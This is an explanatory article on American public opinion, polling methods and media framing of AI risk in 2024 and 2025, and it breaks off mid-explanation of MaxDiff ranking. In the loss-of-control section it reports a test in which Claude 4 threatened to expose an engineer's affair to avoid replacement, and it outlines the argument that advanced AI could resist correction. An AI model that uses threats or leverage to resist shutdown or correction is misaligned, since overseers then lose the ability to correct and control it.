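# Public opinion and media coverage of AI risk in the United States, 2024 and 2025

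## What was the American argument about AI risk in 2024 and 2025?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of ordinary American politics in 2024 and 2025. The debate was mostly about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, code and hold a conversation. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. "AI risk" was a loose name for anything that might go wrong, from losing a first job to human extinction. Most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but hardly any named it as the country's main problem. Meanwhile, partisan media and factions in both parties took up the subject.

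### The main events

- May 30, 2023: Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 29, 2024: California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a bill that, as Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, explained, sought to stop people from using the largest AI models to cause "critical harms".
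- January 20, 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI, the 59th of 78 entries in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- May 28, 2025: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
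- July 1, 2025: The Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, Axios (2025) reported.
- July 23, 2025: The White House released its *AI Action Plan*, a program for faster innovation, more data centers and American leadership abroad.
- October 22, 2025: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until it is safe, with signatories who, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon.
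- December 11, 2025: Trump signed the order that appears as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to work toward preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides them.

Federal AI policy moved toward less regulation throughout 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the July event at which Trump signed his AI orders as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible under little regulation. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led them in Washington. The accelerationists see risks in delay. They think it holds back growth and scientific discovery, and that if superintelligence is coming anyway, the United States should reach it before China. Goldman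 saw experts on the fairness of algorithms and safety researchers who warned of existential risks as the losers. Both groups had worked on AI policy under Biden, and they had often disagreed about priorities.

### The harms

Job loss was the easiest harm to grasp, though people meant different things by it. Some had mass layoffs in mind. Others worried about first jobs. In a scenario Axios described, employers stop creating new posts and stop replacing people who leave, so young graduates can't find entry-level work. The Trump administration took the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. In its plan, which AGORA's database reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it told its statistical agencies to study displacement and the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining where money was available. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July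 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, but Amodei's forecast is still open because its window of one to five years runs to May 2030.

Misuse means that a person does harm and AI makes it easier. SB 1047 dealt with the most severe kinds, and Gluck gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples. Less severe misuse came up in the Senate a year later. According to The Markup (2025), Republicans who broke with their party over the ban on state laws feared, among other things, the spread of realistic "deepfake" videos that impersonate real people.

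The fairness experts and Trump meant different things by "bias." The experts meant software that treats one group of people worse than another, for instance when it screens job applicants, and Colorado passed a law against such "algorithmic discrimination." In the December order, Trump presented the same law as a source of bias, arguing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results," and cited it as an example of states pushing ideology into AI. One of his July orders is titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and in the Action Plan his administration told the federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk management framework. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore both tell a pollster that they worried about biased AI and mean opposite things.

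Concerns about harm to children included chatbots that encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations with minors, along with older complaints about social media. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms appealed to lawmakers to drop the ban on state laws, PBS reported, and a mother from Florida called the ban "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Trump partly accommodated this concern even in the preemption order, which lists child safety first among the subjects on which his planned federal legislation should leave state laws alone.

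The fear about loss of control is that the AI itself does the damage. The argument has several steps, and a skeptic can reject any of them. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system does what its makers intend. If it ended up with other aims, and could plan and persuade better than people can, it might resist correction. Humans could then permanently lose control of their future or die out, outcomes usually called existential risks from AI.

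In May 2025, Axios reported Anthropic's disclosure that its new model, Claude 4, had threatened during testing to reveal an affair by the engineer in charge of replacing it, after reading emails suggesting that it would soon be taken offline. Such a test shows that a model can behave this way under contrived conditions, but it is weak evidence about how often that would happen outside them, and weaker still about extinction. The Trump administration accepted part of the underlying worry. Its Action Plan conceded that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and ordered research into controlling AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense.

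People in the debate grouped these harms differently, in ways that supported their arguments. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom (2024) separated "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes, lost privacy and disruption at work from the catastrophes that the bill addressed. He had signed over a dozen bills about known risks in the previous month. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a rule based on a model's size and cost, because a small specialized model might turn out to be just as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* instead lists the harms together in one sentence, from "human economic obsolescence" through lost liberties to extinction. The long list gives people with different concerns a reason to sign, which is probably part of the reason that both Bannon and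 Hinton did.

### Concern and salience

A pollster who asks how worried people are about AI is measuring concern. Issue salience, by contrast, is how much weight people give an issue compared with all others. Good Authority, a site that explains political science to general readers, stresses that salience is relative because people have limited time and attention. Concern isn't limited in this way, so a person can be very worried about AI, inflation, crime and the climate all at once.

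The traditional way to measure salience is an open-ended question, one that people answer in their own words, about the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix up two things. The first is importance proper, a weight *b* that a person attaches to each issue, where all of that person's weights add up to 1. The second is how much of a problem the issue is at the moment, which Wlezien models as the distance between what the person wants, *S*, and what the person is getting, *Q*. In the simplest version of the model, each issue then has a score:

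score = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

The person names the issue with the highest score, which is the issue's weight multiplied by the person's distance from contentment on it. For example, an invented voter gives prices a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.1, and is 4 points from contentment on prices and 9 points on AI. Prices score 2.0 and AI scores 0.9, so the voter answers "prices" despite being more than twice as dissatisfied about AI. If everyone were like this voter, AI would get 0% in the poll.

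An issue can therefore rise or fall in the rankings because of events unrelated to it. Wlezien found that in Gallup polls from 1945 to 2000, mentions of foreign affairs tended to fall when mentions of the economy rose, and vice versa, but only until the early 1970s. AI is also less likely to be named in response to this question because much of what people feared from it lay in the future, while the question is about problems the country faces now.

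Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two questions and found them strikingly similar. Both mainly reflected how bad conditions were, and Jennings and Wlezien concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A score near zero for AI is therefore good evidence that people ranked other problems above it, but not that they didn't care about it.

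### Agenda setting and framing

If salience is relative, the news might affect it by giving one subject more room than another. Agenda setting is the influence of media on which issues people think matter. The classic study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by McCombs and Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted by issue the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the emphasis among voters was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

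McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just picking up news about the candidate they leaned toward. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. Still, they wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda setting. Editors may follow their readers, and both may follow the candidates or events. The setting also matters. Nine outlets that broadly agreed about the major stories could give a town something like a common agenda, but a regular listener to Bannon's podcast in 2025 and a regular reader of the *New York Times* may not have shared one.

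Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, and EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Agenda-setting theory* rates it nearly as important as the choice of topics. In his Axios interview, for example, Amodei described a future in which "Cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year", the budget balances and a fifth of people have no jobs. Axios put "A white-collar bloodbath" in the headline, but another editor could have led with the cure for cancer. A March 2026 essay, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argues that much of the popular debate in 2025 pitted humans against machines, that this frame had "limited political salience", and that populism against institutions would be a better one. This is a judgment about rhetoric, and the essay offers no polling that compares the two frames.

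### Panels and margins of error

Most surveys in this field draw on standing panels of respondents, and it matters how the pollster recruited them. A probability panel is recruited by random sampling, for example of home addresses, so that people who would never volunteer for a survey still have a chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered for online surveys. The pollster then weights their answers to resemble the population. If people without a college degree make up half as large a share of the panel as of the country, each of them counts about double. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could skew a poll about AI. Opt-in panels are cheap and quick, though, and they work well enough for experiments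 in which random halves of one sample answer different versions of a question.

A margin of error describes how far a survey result may differ from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* has a margin of about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and 19 samples in 20 should give a result within that margin of the true value. With 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin is 3 percentage points either way.

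Small percentages need more care. In a poll of 1,000 people, 1% is ten people. The margin of error is about 0.6 points, so another sample drawn on the same day might easily have included five such people or fifteen. If the next poll put AI at 2%, the increase would be only ten people, which chance alone could produce, though a headline could truthfully say that the share of Americans who call AI the top problem had doubled. A coder who counted "technology" as AI could add a few more. An opt-in panel isn't a random sample, so any margin of error its pollster reports depends on the weights being right.

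## How worried were Americans about AI, and about what?

About half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI throughout 2024 and 2025. Concern had jumped to that level by the summer of 2023, and the overall share then hardly changed for three years. The makeup of this group changed as Democrats caught up with Republicans and adults under 30 closed most of the gap with older people. Fake information and the decline of human thinking worried people more consistently than job loss did. A large minority worried about extinction, though its size depends heavily on the question asked.

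### The Pew and Gallup trends

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing role of AI in everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. By early August 2023 it was 52%. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of AI, but the wording probably mattered little, since the 2021 and 2022 results were so close.

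Since 2023, changes in concern have been too small to mean much. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults from a probability panel in June 2025 and put concern at 50%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. A year later the figure was 52%, with a margin of 1.8 points. The margin of error for the change is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points, so chance alone could produce that increase. Even with random recruitment, the estimates rely on weighting to correct for people who didn't take part. In 2025, 88% of invited panel members answered, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

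National concern about AI stayed flat even as people heard more about it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) showed that overall concern stayed flat partly because concern in different age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, it went from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

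Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) instead describes attitudes that improved for two years and then worsened. Gallup, which runs these surveys with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In May 2023, 40% of 5,458 adults chose "more harm," according to Marken and Nicola's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023). Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the figure had fallen to 31% among 5,835 adults a year later, mostly because people over 30 had changed their views. It was still 31% among 3,007 adults in May 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), but rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for longer, from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before falling to 27%.

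| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: AI does more harm than good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% |

The Pew and Gallup results differ partly because the two series start at different times. Pew's big increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, and Gallup began asking in May 2023, when much of that increase may already have happened. From 2023 on, both series dip and then recover, but the dip is 2 points in one and 9 points in the other.

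The answer options probably explain much of the remaining difference. In Gallup's polls, 50% of respondents said in 2023 that AI did "equal amounts" of harm and good, and 57% said so in 2025, while only 36% to 38% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. Gallup also asked people to judge what AI does, whereas Pew asked how they felt about having more of it. A bookkeeper who thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good might find a chatbot useful at work by 2024 and decide that the harm and good are about equal, but still worry about her daughter's job prospects. Her answer to Gallup would move from "more harm" to the middle, while her answer to Pew would remain "more concerned than excited."

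Offering a neutral answer can greatly reduce the share of people who take a side on AI. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults, offered only two answers about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. 44% chose more harm than good, 38% chose more good than harm, and the rest had no opinion. A month later, Gallup included a neutral answer, and only 31% chose more harm and 12% more good. The answer options may not explain the whole difference, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, which may have made responses more positive. Still, many of those who call AI neutral would probably lean one way if pressed.

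YouGov (2025), which uses an opt-in panel, found that the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in late June 2025. Pew and Gallup, however, found no worsening up to May and June of that year. YouGov surveyed 1,112 people with a margin of error of about 4 points, so a 13-point rise is too large for ordinary sampling error. It may have been an early sign of the more negative views that other pollsters found in 2026, or something particular to people who volunteer for surveys. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year.

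The same poll found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with Pew's 52%. Most of the gap arises because Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people with mixed feelings could count as concerned. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and another 37% were equally concerned and excited, for a total of 89%.

### Party

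Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. In 2023, the figures were about 59% and 46%. In 2021, only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, which was also a smaller share than among Republicans.

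Trump replaced Biden as president between the 2023 and 2025 surveys. Republicans may have become less nervous about a technology that their president was promoting, and Anderson and Bishop did find that more Republicans than Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it. This explanation fits Democrats less well, because their largest increase, 15 points, came between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president.

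Other polls from 2025 also found small party differences. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adults in August, found that 43% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats felt negative about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". But the gap may since have reopened, with Democrats now the more worried party. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Large majorities of both were at least somewhat concerned, so the parties differed mainly in how concerned they were.

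### Fears that people rated

The best single ranking of fears comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, because the same people rated several of them. Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults from a probability panel from August 13 to 18, 2025 (*Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Lange and Alper reported for Reuters that political chaos ranked first, ahead of permanent job loss, the loss of human relationships to AI companions, and electricity use. The table adds results from other 2025 polls. Small differences between pollsters mean little because their questions and answer scales differ.

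| Fear | Share worried | Source and month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information | 86% | Quinnipiac University, April |
| The youngest generation losing the ability to think for itself | 83% | Quinnipiac University, April |
| AI used to stir up political chaos | 77% | Lange and Alper, August |
| Too many people permanently out of work | 71% | Ipsos, August |
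| People giving up human relationships for AI companions | two-thirds | Lange and Alper, August |
| The amount of electricity AI needs | 61% | Lange and Alper, August |
| AI causing the end of the human race | 43% | YouGov, June |
| AI making one's own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | Quinnipiac University, April |

The share of people who were "very concerned" varied more across issues than these totals do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 63% were very concerned about leaders spreading fake information, while 6% of workers were very concerned about their own jobs. YouGov found that 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 16% about human extinction.

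Americans seem more worried about AI's energy use when the question is about the environment. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI.

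Giving people a list of harms invites them to worry about each one, and the order of their concerns changes when they answer in their own words. In June 2025, 57% of adults told Kennedy and colleagues that AI's risks for society were high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that highly. The researchers then asked a random half of the sample the main reason for their risk rating. Of the 1,515 people in that half who had rated the risks high, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, most of them about dependence or laziness. One schoolteacher in her forties listed curiosity, problem-solving and creativity among the traits that AI was "slowly taking over from us".

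The next most common answers were damage to accurate information, at 18%, and human control over AI, at 17%. Crime and other bad uses came to 11%, job loss to only 9% and the environment to 2%, according to Pew Research Center. These answers come only from people who already thought the risks were high, and 16% of them left the question blank, but the contrast with the table is still too large to dismiss. Jobs and electricity rank high mostly when the pollster raises them, while fake information and the decline of human thinking rank near the top however the question is asked.

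### Jobs

Most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the size of the majority depended on the question. In May 2025, Gallup found that 73% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. In McClain and Park's trend, 64% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years in August 2024, and 71% did in June 2026. That question offered a "not sure" option, which about one person in seven chose. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, only 56% said it was in April 2025, but 70% did in March 2026.

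Far fewer workers worried about their own jobs. In August 2025, 62% of adults told YouGov that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, yet only 22% of employed people were very or fairly worried about their current job. These beliefs are compatible, although Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, called the pattern a "Workforce Paradox". Even if unemployment reached 20%, the top of Amodei's forecast, four out of five people who wanted work would have it. Most workers could therefore be right to expect both heavy national job losses and their own jobs to survive. People can also more easily rank a threat below inflation when they expect it to affect someone else.

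The share of workers worried that AI would make their own job obsolete did rise later, from 21% to 30% between the two Quinnipiac polls. Earlier YouGov surveys found no such rise. In June 2025, 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours, the same as in July 2023. The share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% to 31% in ten months. That fall seems inconsistent with the growing pessimism about society in the same survey, and with what every other pollster found about jobs.

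### Extinction

In the longest-running survey question on extinction, YouGov asks people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported that the figure had dropped to 36% by late 2024, in a sample of 1,110. It was 37% in March 2025 and, YouGov reported, 43% that June. Gallup's broader measure of harm similarly fell and then rose, but its rise came about a year later.

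More people express worry when the question is vague. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". "Dominating" could cover anything from killer robots to software that manages employees. Some of these opinions are also loosely held. Android Central (2025) cited an October poll by Yahoo and YouGov as evidence that most Americans think AI will one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". The two views are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still start a nuclear war, but probably few respondents had thought that through.

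Fewer Americans express concern about AI when surveys ask them to compare it with other threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% chose robots or AI. More chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) or an asteroid (22%). In open-ended answers to a Pew Research Center survey, 9% of those who rated AI's risks as high wrote about AI taking over, or about 5% of all adults.

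It seems that around two in five Americans in mid-2025 would tell pollsters they were concerned about AI causing human extinction, but that far fewer thought of it unprompted or regarded it as a leading threat. Being concerned about extinction does not mean expecting it, since people can worry about something they think will almost certainly never happen.

### Age, sex and income

Americans' expectations of AI in their own lives differed sharply by income. In April 2025, 60% of adults in households earning more than $200,000 a year told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day life. In households earning less than $50,000, 26% thought so and 59% expected more harm. In the higher-income group, 35% used AI tools very often, compared with 10% in the lower-income group. The figures can't show whether using AI makes people like it or liking it makes them use it, and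 wealthier people may have better reason to expect gains.

Lower-income Americans were not always the more worried group. When YouGov asked how people felt about AI in general, 46% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more felt negative, compared with 36% of those under $50,000. The higher earners were also somewhat more likely to feel positive, because fewer of them were neutral.

Women were more wary of AI than men. In the same April poll, Quinnipiac found that 51% of women expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, while 30% expected more good. Among men, 37% expected more harm and 46% expected more good. The gap between women and men in expecting harm was 14 points, compared with 4 points between Democrats and Republicans on the same question.

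In 2025, whether older or younger Americans were more worried about AI depended on the question. McClain and Park found that 56% of people 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of those under 30. But Gallup found that young people were more skeptical about AI's overall effects. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over, though the gap was partly because older people were more often unsure. Young adults had heard more about AI and used it more often, so unfamiliarity does not explain their pessimism.

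Adults under 30 became more negative about AI. This is the best-supported change in this period because it appeared in two probability panels that used different questions. The share of this age group who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Job prospects may be part of the reason, as the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in 2026.

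### The public and the experts

People who work on AI were much less worried about it than the public, with some important exceptions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October the same questions. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered policy, ethics and social science as well as engineering.

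| View, 2024 | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
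| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts were as worried as the public about the faults of current systems, such as false information and bias, but far less worried about jobs and human relationships. Truck driving was an exception, perhaps because the experts had self-driving vehicles in mind while the public was thinking of chatbots.

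The experts' optimism may partly reflect their stake in AI as well as their knowledge of it, since they chose to build careers in the field and three-quarters of them expected to benefit personally. The expert results are also unweighted, so they describe only the people who replied. Experts also differed by sex, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. The female experts were still twice as likely as the public as a whole to expect a positive effect, so a shortage of women in the sample could not account for most of the gap between experts and the public.

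In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 experts to rate 18 scenarios, scoring likelihood and damage separately. The scenarios included biased decisions, lost privacy, financial instability, terrorist weapons, the collapse of civilization and human extinction. A single question about "concern" would mix likelihood with damage, much as the "most important problem" question mixes an issue's importance with how bad conditions are.

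Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios much less likely than the others but much more damaging. Voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and existential risks in particular as more likely. This was a difference of degree, and voters still did not think catastrophe probable, which fits YouGov's finding that few of them ranked AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

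Voters and experts differed more clearly on misuse. Relative to other risks, voters saw scenarios such as terrorists with AI weapons as considerably more damaging than experts did, and somewhat more likely. Voters' estimates of different risks also tended to be more closely linked than experts' estimates. Voters who thought misuse likely often thought political conflict likely too, and those who expected political conflict often expected catastrophe. A voter with this outlook can worry about both near-term harms and extinction, since the first may lead to the second.

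Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine learning conferences, offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part in the study. People with strong views on AI risk may have been the most likely to reply. The ratings also cannot show whether voters or experts are right, because they concern future events. The researchers left open whether voters were overreacting to vivid subjects such as terrorism or experts were playing down dangers that they might be helping to create.

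## How high did voters rank AI among their concerns?

Voters ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns. In 18 monthly Gallup polls from 2024 and 2025, no more than 1% of adults named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem. Some pollsters left AI off the lists of issues they gave people. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research placed AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had gained importance faster than any of the others.

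The three methods behind these results measure different aspects of people's priorities. An open-ended question records only what comes to mind first. A list shows how people divide their choices among the issues the pollster included. MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most important of a few issues, also ranks issues that almost nobody would put first.

### Answers in people's own words

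Each month Gallup telephones about 1,000 randomly selected adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Coders sort the answers into several dozen categories. The one closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". People can name more than one problem, so the percentages add up to well over 100.

According to Gallup (2024), the technology category reached 1% in March and April 2024. From June to October, it received less than 0.5% in two months and no answers in the other three. Gallup's *Environment* (2025) shows it below 0.5% in every month from October 2024 to March 2025. Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) shows it still below 0.5% in October and November 2025, then at 1% in December. In that December poll, 26% named the government or poor leadership, 19% immigration, 17% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living.

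Any one of these polls could be off by half a point or so, but sampling error can't explain 18 low results. If 3% of Americans had been giving this answer, some of the polls would have shown it.

The technology category itself is a bigger problem, because it can miss people who had AI in mind. Someone who answers "robots taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment. In December 2025, 3% of adults named unemployment or jobs. Even if all of them were thinking of AI, adding them to the technology answers would give only 4%, a smaller share than named crime that month. Some AI answers may also have been counted under other problems, but that category was only 4% too. The technology category can also overstate concern about AI, since it would include complaints about children's phones.

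Gallup's figures can't show which party cared more about technology. In March 2025, the few people who named it were all women under 55 who called themselves independents, but there were probably fewer than five of them, too few to draw conclusions from.

Answers to Gallup's question can change fast after a big event. In September 2024, 5% of adults named guns and another 2% named school shootings, presumably because of a shooting that month. In October both were below 0.5% or absent. War in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. No event had such an effect on the technology category in the months above, so AI's low score is a poor guide to what people would say after an event such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

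AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, gives people more room. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), it asked 1,146 adults from a probability panel on December 4–8, 2025, to list up to five problems that they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. A person for whom AI came fourth could therefore name it. AI still did not make the top ten, which were:

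| Problem | Share who named it, December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Immigration | 44% |
| Economy, in general | 22% |
| Health care reform | 21% |
| Personal finances and cost of living | 18% |
| Housing costs | 17% |
| Inflation | 17% |
| Education and student debt | 16% |
| Poverty, hunger and homelessness | 14% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 14% |
| Taxes | 13% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The tenth-ranked issue got 13%, and AP-NORC's report gives no figure for AI, so AI's share could be anything from zero to about 12%. The question was also about what the government should work on, and someone worried about AI may not want the government involved or may not believe it would help.

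The ranking also depends on how finely the answers are divided into categories. AP-NORC sorted them with software called Canvs AI, and a human coder checked the results. Between December 2024 and December 2025, "inflation" fell from 29% to 17% while "cost of living" rose from 8% to 18%. People were probably describing much the same problem in different words. Concerns about AI are especially prone to being split across categories, because one person might mention jobs, another electricity bills and a third fake videos.

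### Choosing from a list

When respondents choose from a list of issues, pollsters don't have to code their answers. But an issue that isn't on the list can't rank high, and these polls usually didn't list AI.

Echelon Insights, a polling firm, regularly asks likely voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country. For its *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025), the firm surveyed 1,011 voters on December 11–15 and gave them 15 issues, from the cost of living to gun rights. AI was not among them. Voters could choose "something else" and write in an answer, but only 2% did so as their first choice and 2% as their second, so at most 2% wrote in AI as the biggest issue. This isn't a fair test of how highly voters rank AI, because few people bother to write in an answer when the list already has several issues that matter to them.

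YouGov's *Issue Positions and Importance* (2024), a February survey of 1,000 adult citizens, also left AI off its list of issues. Including AI would have revealed little about its rank, because respondents rated each issue separately. Health care was very important to 67% of them, Social Security to 66% and inflation to 65%, and majorities said the same of crime, education, guns and immigration. Ratings like these are closer to measuring concern than salience.

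Pollsters probably choose their lists from issues that people already talk about, so polls miss new issues for a while. AI doesn't appear in Echelon's 2025 results because it wasn't on the questionnaire, so the results don't show how much voters cared about it.

Echelon Insights' list of issues still had 15 entries in its *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). It had 16 by mid-April, in Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a version of the survey for that news outlet. The full list in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) shows that AI was the issue added.

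Few voters chose AI as a top issue even when it was listed as an option. In June, 1% of 1,012 voters chose it as the biggest issue and 3% as the second biggest, for a combined 4%. On the same measure, 46% chose the cost of living, 29% political corruption, and 23% jobs and the economy. AI tied for tenth place with taxes and drug abuse.

AI was more often a second choice than a first, whereas abortion had 2% of first choices and 1% of second choices. The numbers are small, with perhaps ten people putting AI first and thirty putting it second, but they fit the idea that AI has few single-issue voters and a somewhat larger group who rank it just behind another issue. A pollster who asks only for the biggest issue will miss that larger group.

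### How MaxDiff ranks dozens of issues

Nobody can reliably rank 39 issues. It's hard to say whether child care is your 22nd or 25th priority. Picking the most important of two or three issues is much easier, and MaxDiff relies on this. Each person sees several small sets of issues, and different people see different sets, so no respondent has to see more than a few of the 741 possible pairs.

A statistical model then gives every issue a score. If the score of one issue is higher than the score of another by a gap *d*, the model predicts that the first will win a head-to-head choice with probability

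*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

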